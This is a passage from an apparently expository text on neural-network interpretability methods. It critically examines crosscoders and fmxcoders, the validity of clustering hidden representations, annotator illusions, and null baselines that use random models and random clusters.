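For example, suppose layer 3 contributes 0.5 to a latent, layer 4 contributes 2, and the constant is −1. The latent's activity is then 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5. If its decoder vectors at the two layers are d₃ and d₄, the latent adds 1.5 d₃ to the reconstruction of layer 3 and 1.5 d₄ to that of layer 4.

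The vectors d₃ and d₄ can point in different directions, so a crosscoder can follow a concept whose direction changes between layers. But the latent has only one activity for the token, so unlike a latent in a multi-layer SAE, it can't be on at layer 3 and off at layer 4. Researchers usually judge where a crosscoder latent matters by the lengths of its decoder vectors. If the length of d₄ is near zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of layer 4.

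Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder achieved a substantially lower loss, so the layers' contents must overlap a lot. We would expect this because the residual stream copies information from layer to layer. However, each crosscoder latent has weights for every layer, so training takes more computation. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

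Most latents' decoder directions were much more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even at layers where the decoder vectors remained long. Lindsey and colleagues take the drift as a sign that the model does more than pass these concepts along unchanged. But a decoder vector can also include other information that the model adds on the same tokens. Suppose v represents "Scott" at layer 3, and later layers always add a vector w for "surname" that is as long as v and at right angles to it. The decoder vector at layer 9 will then be close to v + w, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to v, even though v is still present and unchanged.

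A shared dictionary can also describe some layers much better than others. For *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), researchers trained one crosscoder on 17 points inside a small model that writes simple stories. They then replaced the model's internal values with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured

fidelity = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

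A fidelity of 1 means that the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as without it, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than a set of zeros. Fidelity fell from above 0.9 at the first layer to 0.13 at the last. The dictionary had only 1,536 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so a larger one might have done better.

### Decoder lengths depend on the training penalty

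The way researchers enforce sparsity partly determines how evenly a latent's decoder vectors spread over the layers. Lindsey and colleagues penalize each active latent according to the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths. If a latent's contributions to two layers have lengths 3 and 4, its penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. Replacing it with two latents, one for each layer, would give the same total penalty, so this penalty doesn't favour sharing a latent across layers.

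Another option is to penalize the joint length of the two vectors, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The shared latent then has a smaller penalty than two separate ones, whose penalties would still total 7. Many recent crosscoders instead use TopK or its variant BatchTopK, which limit the number of active latents without penalizing their lengths. A shared latent counts as one toward that limit, and two separate latents count as two.

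Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared these rules on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They counted a latent as exclusive to a layer if more than 90% of the latent's summed decoder length was in that layer. TopK and the joint penalty produced no exclusive latents. With the summed penalty at its weakest setting, 7% of latents were exclusive to layer 12 and 21% to layer 16. At the strongest setting, which left about 63 latents active per token, these shares fell to 0.02% and 1%. Whether the two layers appear to have concepts of their own therefore depends on the training rule.

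A short decoder vector can also give the false impression that a concept is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares a base model with its chat version using crosscoders that have a separate decoder for each model rather than for each layer. The summed penalty could shrink a latent's decoder vector to zero for the base model even when the base model's representations contained the concept. In other cases, different latents represented the same content in the base model. Many latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model were therefore present in both. Using BatchTopK greatly reduced the problem. The summed penalty has the same form when the decoders belong to different layers, so a concept may be present in a layer even if its decoder vector there has zero length.

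### Silencing one layer at a time

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) argue in *fmxcoders* that decoder lengths make latents look more persistent than they are. They trained crosscoders on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, and BatchTopK kept about 64 of them active per token.

To find out which layers a latent depends on, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and left the other seven intact. If z is the latent's normal activity and z₋l is its activity without layer l, its dependence on that layer is

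S_l = average of |z − z₋l| / z.

Functional coherence is the sum of these dependences divided by the largest one:

(S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / max(S₁, …, S₈).

If the dependences are (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), functional coherence is 2/1 = 2. It is 8 if all eight are equal and 1 if only one layer matters. Norm coherence is the same ratio calculated from the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors.

On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that the latents depend on one or two layers on average, although their decoder vectors spread almost evenly over all eight. But a functional coherence of 2 doesn't always mean that a latent depends on two layers. A latent with a dependence of 1 on one layer and 1/7 on each of the other seven also scores 2. An average of 2 could also arise if three quarters of the latents scored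 1 and the rest scored 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and became shorter on either side, sometimes abruptly. Demou and colleagues, in contrast, describe decoder lengths that are spread evenly across layers as an established property of crosscoders. The training rule may explain the difference, since Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty and Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK, which favours sharing latents across layers.

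The two scores also conflict less than they seem to, because norm coherence describes the decoder and functional coherence describes the encoder. Suppose the residual stream carries the direction for "Scott" unchanged through all eight layers. The encoder can then detect the name by reading only one layer, and the decoder can use that one activation to reconstruct the direction at all eight. Norm coherence would be 8 and functional coherence 1, even though the name persists at every layer.

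In the crosscoders of McDougall and colleagues, each latent takes its input from a single layer by design, and its decoder can contribute to that layer and later ones. Every latent would therefore have a functional coherence of 1, however many layers its concept persisted across. When Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar design, it needed a dictionary three to four times larger to perform as well as a crosscoder that takes input from all layers. Taking input from several layers seems to help, although part of the difference may arise because a latent that takes its input from layer 10 can't help to reconstruct layers 1 to 9.

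Low functional coherence is therefore a property of the dictionary, and doesn't show that the model's concepts are confined to one or two layers. But it weakens the case for persistence based on decoder lengths. If a latent takes nearly all its input from layer 9, its long decoder vectors for other layers show that its activity helps to predict those layers' representations, but not that the concept could be detected from them.

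Differences in scale between layers may also lower the score. Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer separately before training, as do McDougall and colleagues, so that the layers count about equally despite their different vector lengths. Demou and colleagues describe no such step, and their loss weights the squared error equally at every layer, so the layers with the longest vectors might dominate training.

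### Shared factors and random masking

Demou and colleagues propose two changes to the crosscoder and call the result an fmxcoder, short for "factorized masked crosscoder". In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent's vectors at different layers are separate sets of numbers, and nothing in the training links them. The first change builds them all from shared parts. In the main version, entry j of latent i's vector at layer l is

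trace(A_j B_i C_l),

where A_j, B_i and C_l are matrices that belong to the entry, the latent and the layer, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. If each matrix were a single number, a latent with B = 2 and layers with C = 1 and C = 1.5 would have vectors 2A and 3A. Changing B to 4 would double both. With larger matrices, a latent's direction can differ between layers, but a change to its matrix still affects all its vectors together. For Pythia-410M, each layer's matrix has just 27 × 7 = 189 entries, which all 16,384 latents share.

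The second change is random masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero for each token, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is missing for about 34% of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸). Masking favors latents that draw on many layers, because losing one layer removes all the input to a latent that depends only on that layer, but only an eighth of the input to a latent that depends equally on all eight.

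To measure how well latents detect known categories, Demou and colleagues used six classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story or the language of a text. For each task they picked the single latent that best separated the classes in training examples, then tested it on new ones. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the detected examples are correct with how many of the correct examples the latent detects. Averaged over the tasks, the scores were:

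| Model | Separate SAEs | Ordinary crosscoder | Shared factors only | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The paper also reports that, compared with ordinary crosscoders, fmxcoders reduced reconstruction error by 25 to 50%, roughly doubled functional coherence, and produced 3 to 13 times as many latents that a language model judged semantically coherent. The main results come from training each version of each model's dictionary once.

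### Which gains depend on masking?

The paper reports that shared factors and masking together improve F1 by 10 to 30 points. But that range fits the version without masking, which gained 11 to 31 points over the ordinary crosscoder. With masking, the gain was 6 to 24 points. Functional coherence, however, stayed near 2 with shared factors alone and rose only when the researchers added masking.

No version had both the highest F1 and the highest coherence. In further tests on Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% increased functional coherence from about 2 to 4, while average F1 fell by up to 14 points. The latents that best detected the test categories therefore came from dictionaries with low functional coherence, which is evidence against treating dependence on many layers as a general sign of a better concept.

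The lower reconstruction error doesn't depend on masking either. On Gemma-2-2B, the squared error was 3.29 for the ordinary crosscoder, 2.03 with shared factors, and 2.07 with both shared factors and masking. Separate SAEs had an even lower error of 1.58. On GPT-2 Small, however, both fmxcoders had a lower error than the SAEs.

These errors are more informative than the share of variance explained, which can be high even for a poor dictionary. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 96% of the variance at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, because a few tokens have extremely large values there. A dictionary that captured only that direction would therefore score 96%. Demou and colleagues' ordinary crosscoder explained 97% of the variance across layers 8 to 15 of the same model.

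The gains from shared factors support the idea that neighbouring layers have a common structure, but they don't show that ordinary crosscoders can't represent it. Multiplying out an fmxcoder's matrices gives the weights of an ordinary crosscoder with the same output. The ordinary crosscoder could therefore have matched the fmxcoder's error and F1, but its training didn't find those weights. Demou and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for every version, so different settings might narrow the gap.

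Functional coherence rises as a direct result of the training objective. Masking sets a layer's input to zero during training, and the test for functional coherence does the same afterwards. The higher score shows that training made the latents robust to a missing layer, but it can't show that the model's concepts persist more than the earlier measurements suggested. A test that replaced a layer's input with another token's representation would resemble the training less.

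Masking raised reconstruction error only slightly, which provides some evidence about the model. If each layer held mostly its own information, latents that draw on many layers would reconstruct it poorly, and error would have risen sharply. Much of the information must therefore be available from several of the eight layers, though copying between layers could explain this.

The number of semantically coherent latents is harder to interpret, because the paper compares only the masked fmxcoder with the ordinary crosscoder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given each latent's most strongly activating tokens and up to two passages of context. It scored each latent from 0 to 1 for shared meaning and, separately, for surface patterns such as punctuation. A latent counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface patterns, and as a surface latent if the reverse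 was true.

| Model | Semantic latents, crosscoder | Semantic latents, fmxcoder | Surface latents, crosscoder | Surface latents, fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

Semantic latents became more common on all four models, but even on Gemma-2-2B they made up only 20% of the dictionary. Surface latents also increased on three of the models, so part of the gain comes from more latents having any clear pattern at all. The shared factors might account for much of the increase, since they improved F1 even without masking. Scoring the unmasked fmxcoder in the same way would separate their effect from that of masking.

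The judge's instructions also gave "US states and cities" and negative-emotion words as examples of shared meaning, and digits and closing braces as examples of surface patterns. The paper's own example latents are of the same kinds, so the instructions may have made the judge more likely to sort latents as the researchers did. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that affordable judges such as GPT-4o-mini don't always reliably distinguish meaning from surface form.

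Comparing latents within one dictionary gives better evidence for a link between coherence and meaning. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and one for negative-emotion words had 7.0. Latents for digits and closing braces scored 1.0. All of these latents were trained with the same masking, so masking alone can't explain why some spread over the layers and others did not. But the paper lists only five latents from each end of the scale. A fairer test would correlate functional coherence with the judge's scores across all latents in a dictionary trained without masking.

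## How can a real cluster be told from one the method imposed?

A clustering algorithm set to produce 1,000 clusters will produce them from any data with at least 1,000 points, whether the data are random numbers or BERT's hidden representations. The existence of a cluster is therefore no evidence that the model groups the words in it together. A cluster counts as a discovery only if it has some property that the algorithm doesn't guarantee.

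### Why no clustering method is neutral

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves that no clustering method has all three of scale invariance, richness and consistency, which are properties a method ought to have. Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged. Richness means that the method can return any division of the points, given suitable distances. Consistency means that the clusters stay the same if points within a cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move farther apart.

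A short argument shows why. Richness means that some set of distances D makes the method put every point in its own cluster, and another set E makes it put all the points in one cluster. We can multiply all the distances in E by a number large enough that each exceeds the corresponding distance in D. Scale invariance requires the method to still return one cluster. But we can also get these enlarged distances by starting with D and moving every pair of points farther apart. Consistency then requires every point to stay in its own cluster, which contradicts the previous result.

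Every practical method lacks at least one of these properties. Fixing K at 1,000 violates richness, because the method returns 1,000 groups even if the data contain 400, or none. The Leaders algorithm that Hawasly and colleagues tried groups vectors within a set distance, so it is not scale-invariant. This matters when comparing layers, because hidden representations tend to grow longer with depth in many models. The same distance would then produce more groups at late layers, even if the arrangement of the vectors had not changed.

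Clusters can still be real, because the theorem concerns methods that must handle every possible set of distances. Some data fall into groups so far apart that any sensible method finds them. But the theorem does mean that a result partly reflects the choice of method.

What counts as a real cluster also depends on the purpose. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) argues that researchers should state what they mean by a "true" cluster. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) distinguishes constructive aims, where researchers divide data for practical reasons, from realist aims, where they want to discover groups that already exist. Dividing BERT's vocabulary into 1,000 readable portions would be a constructive aim. Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al. have a realist aim, since they present their clusters as concepts the model has learned.

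A cluster in a language model could be called "real" because few hidden representations lie between it and the next cluster, because it recurs in new text, or because its separation from other clusters affects the model's predictions. A cluster can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

### What stability can and cannot show

Researchers often defend a clustering by showing that it is stable. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the usual procedure. The researcher draws random subsamples of the data or adds a little noise, clusters each version, and measures how much the results differ:

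Instab(K) = average of d(C, C′).

Here C and C′ are the clusterings of two versions, and d is a distance between them, such as the share of points whose cluster differs under the best matching of labels. If the instability is very high, the clusters depend on which points happened to be in the sample. Von Luxburg considers it clear that nobody should use a completely unstable clustering.

Low instability is much weaker evidence. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) studies algorithms that minimise an objective. K-Means, for example, minimises the average squared distance between a point and its nearest centre. The paper proves that, with enough data, such an algorithm is stable whenever a single clustering minimises the objective. If points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best solution for any K is to cut the interval into K equal pieces, so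 K-Means is stable for every K although the data contain no clusters.

In another of their examples, the points fill two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With K = 3, K-Means must split one of them. If both hold the same number of points, splitting either is equally good, so the algorithm returns centres at 2, 13 and 15 for some samples and at 1, 3 and 14 for others. This instability correctly suggests that three is the wrong number. But if the right-hand interval holds slightly more points, splitting it gives a smaller total squared distance between the points and their centres. The algorithm then always returns 2, 13 and 15, and three clusters look stable even though there are only two groups. Because real data are seldom perfectly symmetric, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters.

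Their theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the clustering that minimizes its objective function. K-Means often stops at a worse solution, and hierarchical clustering never undoes a merge, so either could be unstable on data with real clusters. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) later showed that a clustering is stable if few points lie near its boundaries, but that a stable clustering can also have many points there, so stability alone doesn't show that there is a gap between clusters.

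With 1,000 clusters, even the measure of disagreement can mislead. Ben-David and colleagues use the share of pairs of points that one clustering puts together and the other separates. For two unrelated clusterings into 1,000 equal clusters, this share is only

2 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.002,

because almost every pair is apart in both. The clusterings would agree on 99.8% of pairs by chance. One remedy that von Luxburg describes is to divide the instability by its value on null data, which have the same range but no clusters.

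### Choices behind the BERT clusters

Sajjad and colleagues explain in an appendix why they set K, the number of clusters, by hand. The elbow method plots the total squared distance between points and their cluster means against K, and picks the K at the bend in the curve, after which adding clusters reduces the total much less. They found that the total kept falling without a bend, and that large values of K produced many clusters of fewer than five words. Data without clusters can also lack a bend. For points spread evenly along a line, the average squared distance falls in proportion to 1/K², which is a smooth curve. But groups nested inside larger groups can produce a smooth curve too, so the missing bend doesn't prove that BERT has no clusters.

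The silhouette method compares a point's average distance a from its own cluster with its average distance b from the nearest other cluster. The score for each point is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. The average score was highest at K = 10. Sajjad and colleagues judged ten clusters to be too few, tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200, and settled on 1,000 as a compromise, noting that it might not be the best value. So the only measure of separation they report favoured a hundredth as many clusters as they used. The clusters they describe may be readable subdivisions of much broader groups.

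Ward's criterion, which chooses the merge that adds least to the total spread, also favours compact clusters of similar size. Suppose 100 points form a strip from (0, 0) to (10, 0), and five more lie together at (2.5, 3). Most people would see a strip and a small separate group. If the algorithm has already built the two halves of the strip, joining them would add

(50 × 50)/100 × 5² = 625

to the total spread. Joining the small group to the left half adds only (50 × 5)/55 × 3² ≈ 41. With K = 2, the algorithm therefore absorbs the separate group and leaves the strip cut in half.

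Single linkage, which merges the clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, would keep the strip whole, but it can also join unrelated groups through a chain of stray points. Dalvi and colleagues mention it as one way to save memory and warn that it relies on its own assumptions about the shape of the space and the noise in the data.

Dalvi and colleagues found that assigning new words to the nearest cluster mean worked poorly, and they blamed irregular cluster shapes. But they had formed the clusters with Ward's criterion, which favors compact, round ones. If BERT's natural groups are irregular, Ward's criterion was poorly suited to finding them. The same failure would also occur if the cluster boundaries cut through a continuous cloud of vectors, because many new tokens would then lie almost equally close to several means. Measuring how many tokens lie near the boundaries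 would help decide between these explanations.

The clusters also depend on how the researchers measure distance. Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all 768 entries of two vectors, so a few entries with large differences can make up most of the total. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 20 across tokens and each of the other 767 has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared difference between two random tokens is twice the variance, which comes to 800 for the first entry and about 384 for the others combined. The first entry would then account for about two thirds of the distance.

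A single direction can dominate in practice, as Delisle and Tan found in Pythia-1.4B, though it may not in BERT. A large entry may have little effect on the model's output if later layers give it a small weight. Sajjad and colleagues left the vectors untransformed to stay true to the original space, but using raw distance is also a methodological choice. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that accounting for the main directions of variation might make the analysis more controlled. A simple check would be to rescale all entries to the same variance, cluster again and see which clusters remain.

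ConceptX limits each word to ten occurrences, which stops very common words from filling the clusters but can leave out a word's rarer senses. If "train" is a verb in 5% of its occurrences, a random sample of ten has only a 40% chance of including the verb (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Why similar percentages don't settle the matter

Sajjad and colleagues reply that their layer trends held with 600 clusters and with a second sample of words. This is good evidence that the trends don't depend on one particular setting, but it covers only the percentages of matching clusters, not which words are grouped together.

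The results at 1,000 and 600 clusters are also not independent, because hierarchical clustering gets from 1,000 to 600 by making 400 more merges. Those merges can involve at most 800 of the 1,000 clusters, so at least 200 remain unchanged whatever the data look like. The rest of the 600 are combinations of the original clusters.

The second sample is more independent, but it is hard to use for checking whether the same words cluster together again. The main data contain words that occur at least ten times, and the second sample contains words that occur two to ten times. If both counts refer to the same text, the samples can share only words that occur exactly ten times. A better test would take the same words from two separate sets of sentences, cluster the words separately in each set, and check whether the same words group together in both.

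### How often would random clusters match a category?

Alignment with a human category seems to offer independent evidence, but random groups of words can also align. The following calculation is hypothetical. Suppose 60% of tokens are nouns and a cluster contains 50 tokens. It aligns with "noun" if at least 45 of them are nouns. If the algorithm had picked the tokens independently at random, the probability would be

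Σ C(50, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁵⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 45 to 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of 50. This comes to about 3 in a million.

The tokens in a cluster are not independent, however, because occurrences of one word tend to stay together. If the cluster consists of five words with ten occurrences each, and each word is always or never a noun, it aligns only if all five are nouns. The probability is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The number of different words therefore matters far more than the number of tokens:

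| Make-up of a 50-token cluster | Chance of at least 90% nouns | Expected matches among 1,000 such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words, one occurrence each | 0.0003% | 0.003 |
| 25 words, two occurrences each | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 10 words, five occurrences each | 4.6% | 46 |
| 5 words, ten occurrences each | 7.8% | 78 |

Sajjad and colleagues grouped about 25,000 words into 1,000 clusters. If all occurrences of each word stayed together, the average cluster would have 25 words and would rarely match "noun" by chance. But a cluster of two words would match by chance 36% of the time in this example, which fits the researchers' warning that very small clusters produce high but wrong alignment scores.

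The likelihood of a chance match also depends on how common the category is. If only 10% of words belong to it, a random five-word cluster matches about once in 100,000 cases. A match with a rare category is therefore much stronger evidence than a match with "noun". But the overall figures in ConceptX count a match with any category, so each cluster has many chances to match something. The CCG grammatical tag set alone has 1,272 tags.

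Researchers could measure the chance rate by shuffling whole words between clusters, as in the null baseline for overlap between layers, and counting the matches. Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Sajjad and colleagues report such a baseline. Beating it would show that the clusters aren't random groups of words, but it wouldn't show why the algorithm grouped those words. Words that end in "tion" are nearly all nouns, so an algorithm that grouped words by spelling would beat the baseline too.

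### People find themes in almost anything

Human judgement is no more reliable if readers see only the clusters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how easily people find meaning in a model's activity. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector of a special token that BERT uses to represent the whole input. They then found the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron, meaning a single entry of this vector.

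For example, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most suggested a clear but different concept in each of three datasets. Among the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with dates. In the novels, they described people taking objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

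To see how general this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing where each set came from. Some sets came from neurons, some from random directions in the space, and some were random sentences from one collection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
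| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

At least one annotator saw a pattern in just over half of the sets of ten random sentences, so a study needs a baseline and more than one annotator. But the patterns for neurons and random directions were stronger. They covered almost seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five for random sentences, so the annotators were responding to something in BERT. Random directions did as well as neurons, however, so a readable pattern doesn't show that a particular neuron is special. The annotators also found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

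Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error and partly to two features of the data. First, the four collections of sentences occupy different regions of BERT's space, so each collection has a different kind of sentence farthest along a given direction. Second, nearby sentences within a region resemble one another, so the few farthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

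They also found some evidence for directions that keep their meaning across collections of text. For each neuron, they checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as its activity increased. In the novels, 13.4% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise, as did 11.3% in one of the Wikipedia sets. If the patterns in the two collections were unrelated, about 1.5% of pairs would rise in both, but 3.0% did. Some directions therefore carry over from one collection to the other, although most of the patterns don't.

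If nearby vectors belong to related words throughout the space, any small region will look meaningful, wherever the clustering algorithm draws its boundary. Annotators judged a high share of Dalvi and colleagues' clusters meaningful. This is good evidence that neighbouring vectors are related, but weaker evidence that the boundaries come from the model. Most pairs of sibling clusters also made sense as one group, so meaningfulness alone is no reason to prefer 1,000 clusters to fewer.

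A useful baseline would be to choose tokens at random, group each with its nearest neighbours, and mix these groups with the real clusters. If annotators found both equally meaningful, the clustering would have shown nothing beyond the similarity of neighbouring tokens.

Using varied text reduces the risk of the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses text from a large mixed collection to examine neurons that promote one particular next token. It argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently, and reports that the top examples came from at least two parts of the collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text. The BERT clusters came entirely from 2018 news, so a cluster of football players may partly reflect how newspapers write about them.

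Intruder tests make it harder for readers to invent a theme. Researchers developed them for topic models, which sort the words of a text collection into themes. A reader sees, for example, five words from one cluster and one from another, in random order, and has to pick the odd one out. A reader who imagines a theme that the cluster doesn't have will do no better on average than guessing, which succeeds one time in six.

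The choice of intruder determines what the test shows. If readers can pick out "penalties" from a list of German towns, that shows only that neighbouring vectors are related, whereas picking out an Austrian town would support the boundary between two neighbouring clusters. For BERT's clusters of percentages and sums of money, readers would also need to see the sentences the numbers appear in, because "9.6" could belong to either cluster.

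### Checks that don't rely on a reader

Null data show what the algorithm produces when there are no clusters to find. One method von Luxburg describes is to shuffle each entry of the vectors separately across the data points. The first entry of the vector for "Musa" might go to "Monday" and its second entry to "penalties". Each entry keeps its range of values, but the relations between entries disappear. Real vectors can easily look more clustered than this shuffled data even if they form one continuous cloud, because their entries are correlated. A stricter test would use random points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same correlations as the real vectors. One can also analyse a network with random weights to see what the architecture and the input produce without training.

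Resampling can test individual clusters as well as the whole result. A researcher could cluster many random halves of the sentences and measure how much each original cluster overlaps with its closest match in each half, counting only the tokens in that half. Von Luxburg warns that large changes to the data can destroy real structure, while very small ones make any clustering look stable. Also leaving out every occurrence of some words would expose clusters that reappear only because each word's occurrences stay together.

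Density-based methods look for the gaps directly. In a common version, a point counts as dense if it has a minimum number of neighbours within a set radius. The method joins dense points that lie within this radius of each other and leaves isolated points ungrouped. It would keep the strip in the earlier example whole and would not cut an even spread of points into 1,000 pieces. But someone has to choose the radius and the minimum number, and the method works less well in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where distances between points tend to become similar.

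Held-out prediction, or testing a result on data that wasn't used to produce it, is useful only if the target is well chosen. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new words to their clusters, and it did fairly well on held-out data, which shows that the clusters occupy learnable regions. However, a classifier could also learn to assign new points to arbitrary pieces of a line, because it only has to learn where the cuts are. A stronger test is whether a cluster predicts something that the clustering didn't use, such as the model's next token.

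### A worked case with thirteen candidates and three nulls

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) combined null clusters with a prediction test of this kind. The study looks for a shape that would represent a model's uncertainty between several possibilities. For example, a model predicting whether a text will continue in the first, second or third person might represent the probabilities as three numbers that add up to 1, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). All such combinations form a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Earlier research had found such shapes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences.

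Levinson used an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and clustered the latents' directions rather than tokens. One run produced 512 clusters and another 768. Levinson selected 13 of these clusters because their combined activity seemed to fit a triangle or a shape with four corners. As a null comparison, Levinson randomly divided the latents into groups of the same sizes as the real clusters and applied the same geometric criteria, which three of the random groups met.

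The main worry was that a triangle can appear without any mixture, because three latents might each respond to a different kind of text and together cover three corners. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position in the triangle predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the cluster does. Levinson also tested whether the model's predictions differ more between corners than within them, and whether pushing the representation towards a corner changes the generated text as expected.

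| Test | 13 candidate clusters | 3 null clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ more between corners than within them | 13 pass | 3 pass |
| Position predicts better than the best single latent | 5 pass | 0 pass |
| Steering score, from 0 to 1 | 0.118 to 0.419 (8 clusters tested) | 0.150 to 0.358 |

The nulls were useful in the first and last of these tests. Without them, a result of 13 out of 13 would have looked like strong support. The steering scores were also all positive, but only one candidate cluster scored higher than the best null. That cluster seemed to separate first-person, second-person and third-person text, although a language model could hardly recognise examples from the second-person corner.

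Levinson treats the 5 to 0 result on prediction as the central finding. Three nulls are too few to support it. If five of the 16 clusters passed for reasons unrelated to whether they were real or null, the chance that all three nulls would be among the 11 failures is

(11 × 10 × 9) / (16 × 15 × 14) ≈ 0.29.

The same pattern would therefore arise by chance about 29% of the time. To bring this below 5% with the same five passes among the candidates, at least nine nulls would have needed to fail. The paper reports much smaller probabilities for individual clusters, some below 10⁻¹⁵, but these measure how consistently the position beat the single latent over 50 next tokens in one cluster, not how reliably real clusters differ from null ones.

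The nulls also differed from the candidates in size. They had 17, 47 and 51 latents, while the candidates had between 4 and 26. A larger cluster has more latents to pick from, which makes it harder for the position to outperform the best one.

The prediction test also doesn't fully exclude the possibility that three latents mark three separate kinds of text. Suppose the log-probability of a certain next token is −1, −2 and −3 in three equally common kinds of text, and each latent is active in only one kind, so there are no mixtures. The position in the triangle then explains all the variation, because it identifies the kind of text exactly. The best single latent separates only one kind from the other two and explains 75%. The position would pass the test because it combines information from several latents. Levinson regards tokens from the interior of the triangle as more informative, and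 four clusters passed there, but even there a combination of latents has an advantage over one. A fairer test would compare the position with two or three latents together.

Levinson first applied the method to a small transformer trained on sequences from five known sources, and it recovered all five. Without this positive control, failures among null clusters could mean that the method rarely finds anything.

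## Do the methods find less in random models than in trained ones?

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about language. If the concepts a method finds in such a model score as well as those it finds in a trained model, the score is no evidence that training produced the trained model's concepts. Likewise, if a dictionary of random directions scores as well as one learned by an SAE, a good score doesn't show that the SAE found the right directions. These comparisons are null baselines, like clustering artificial data that has no clusters, but they keep the real text and randomize the model or the dictionary.

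Probing research used an earlier form of the idea. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "train" might always be a 7 and "Monday" always a 3. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on a real task, such as naming parts of speech, minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of the 95% may come from memorising words.

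*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison with random models into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to many randomized copies of the model and calculates

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random models).

If none of 19 random models scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. With a single random model, p can't fall below 1/2, so one comparison can show that a measure is weak but can't establish that a trained model is better.

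### Scrambling the weights of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Re-randomized, with embeddings | All weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained matrix | Each token has one fixed vector |
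| Re-randomized, without embeddings | All weights except the embedding and output matrices | The trained token vectors |
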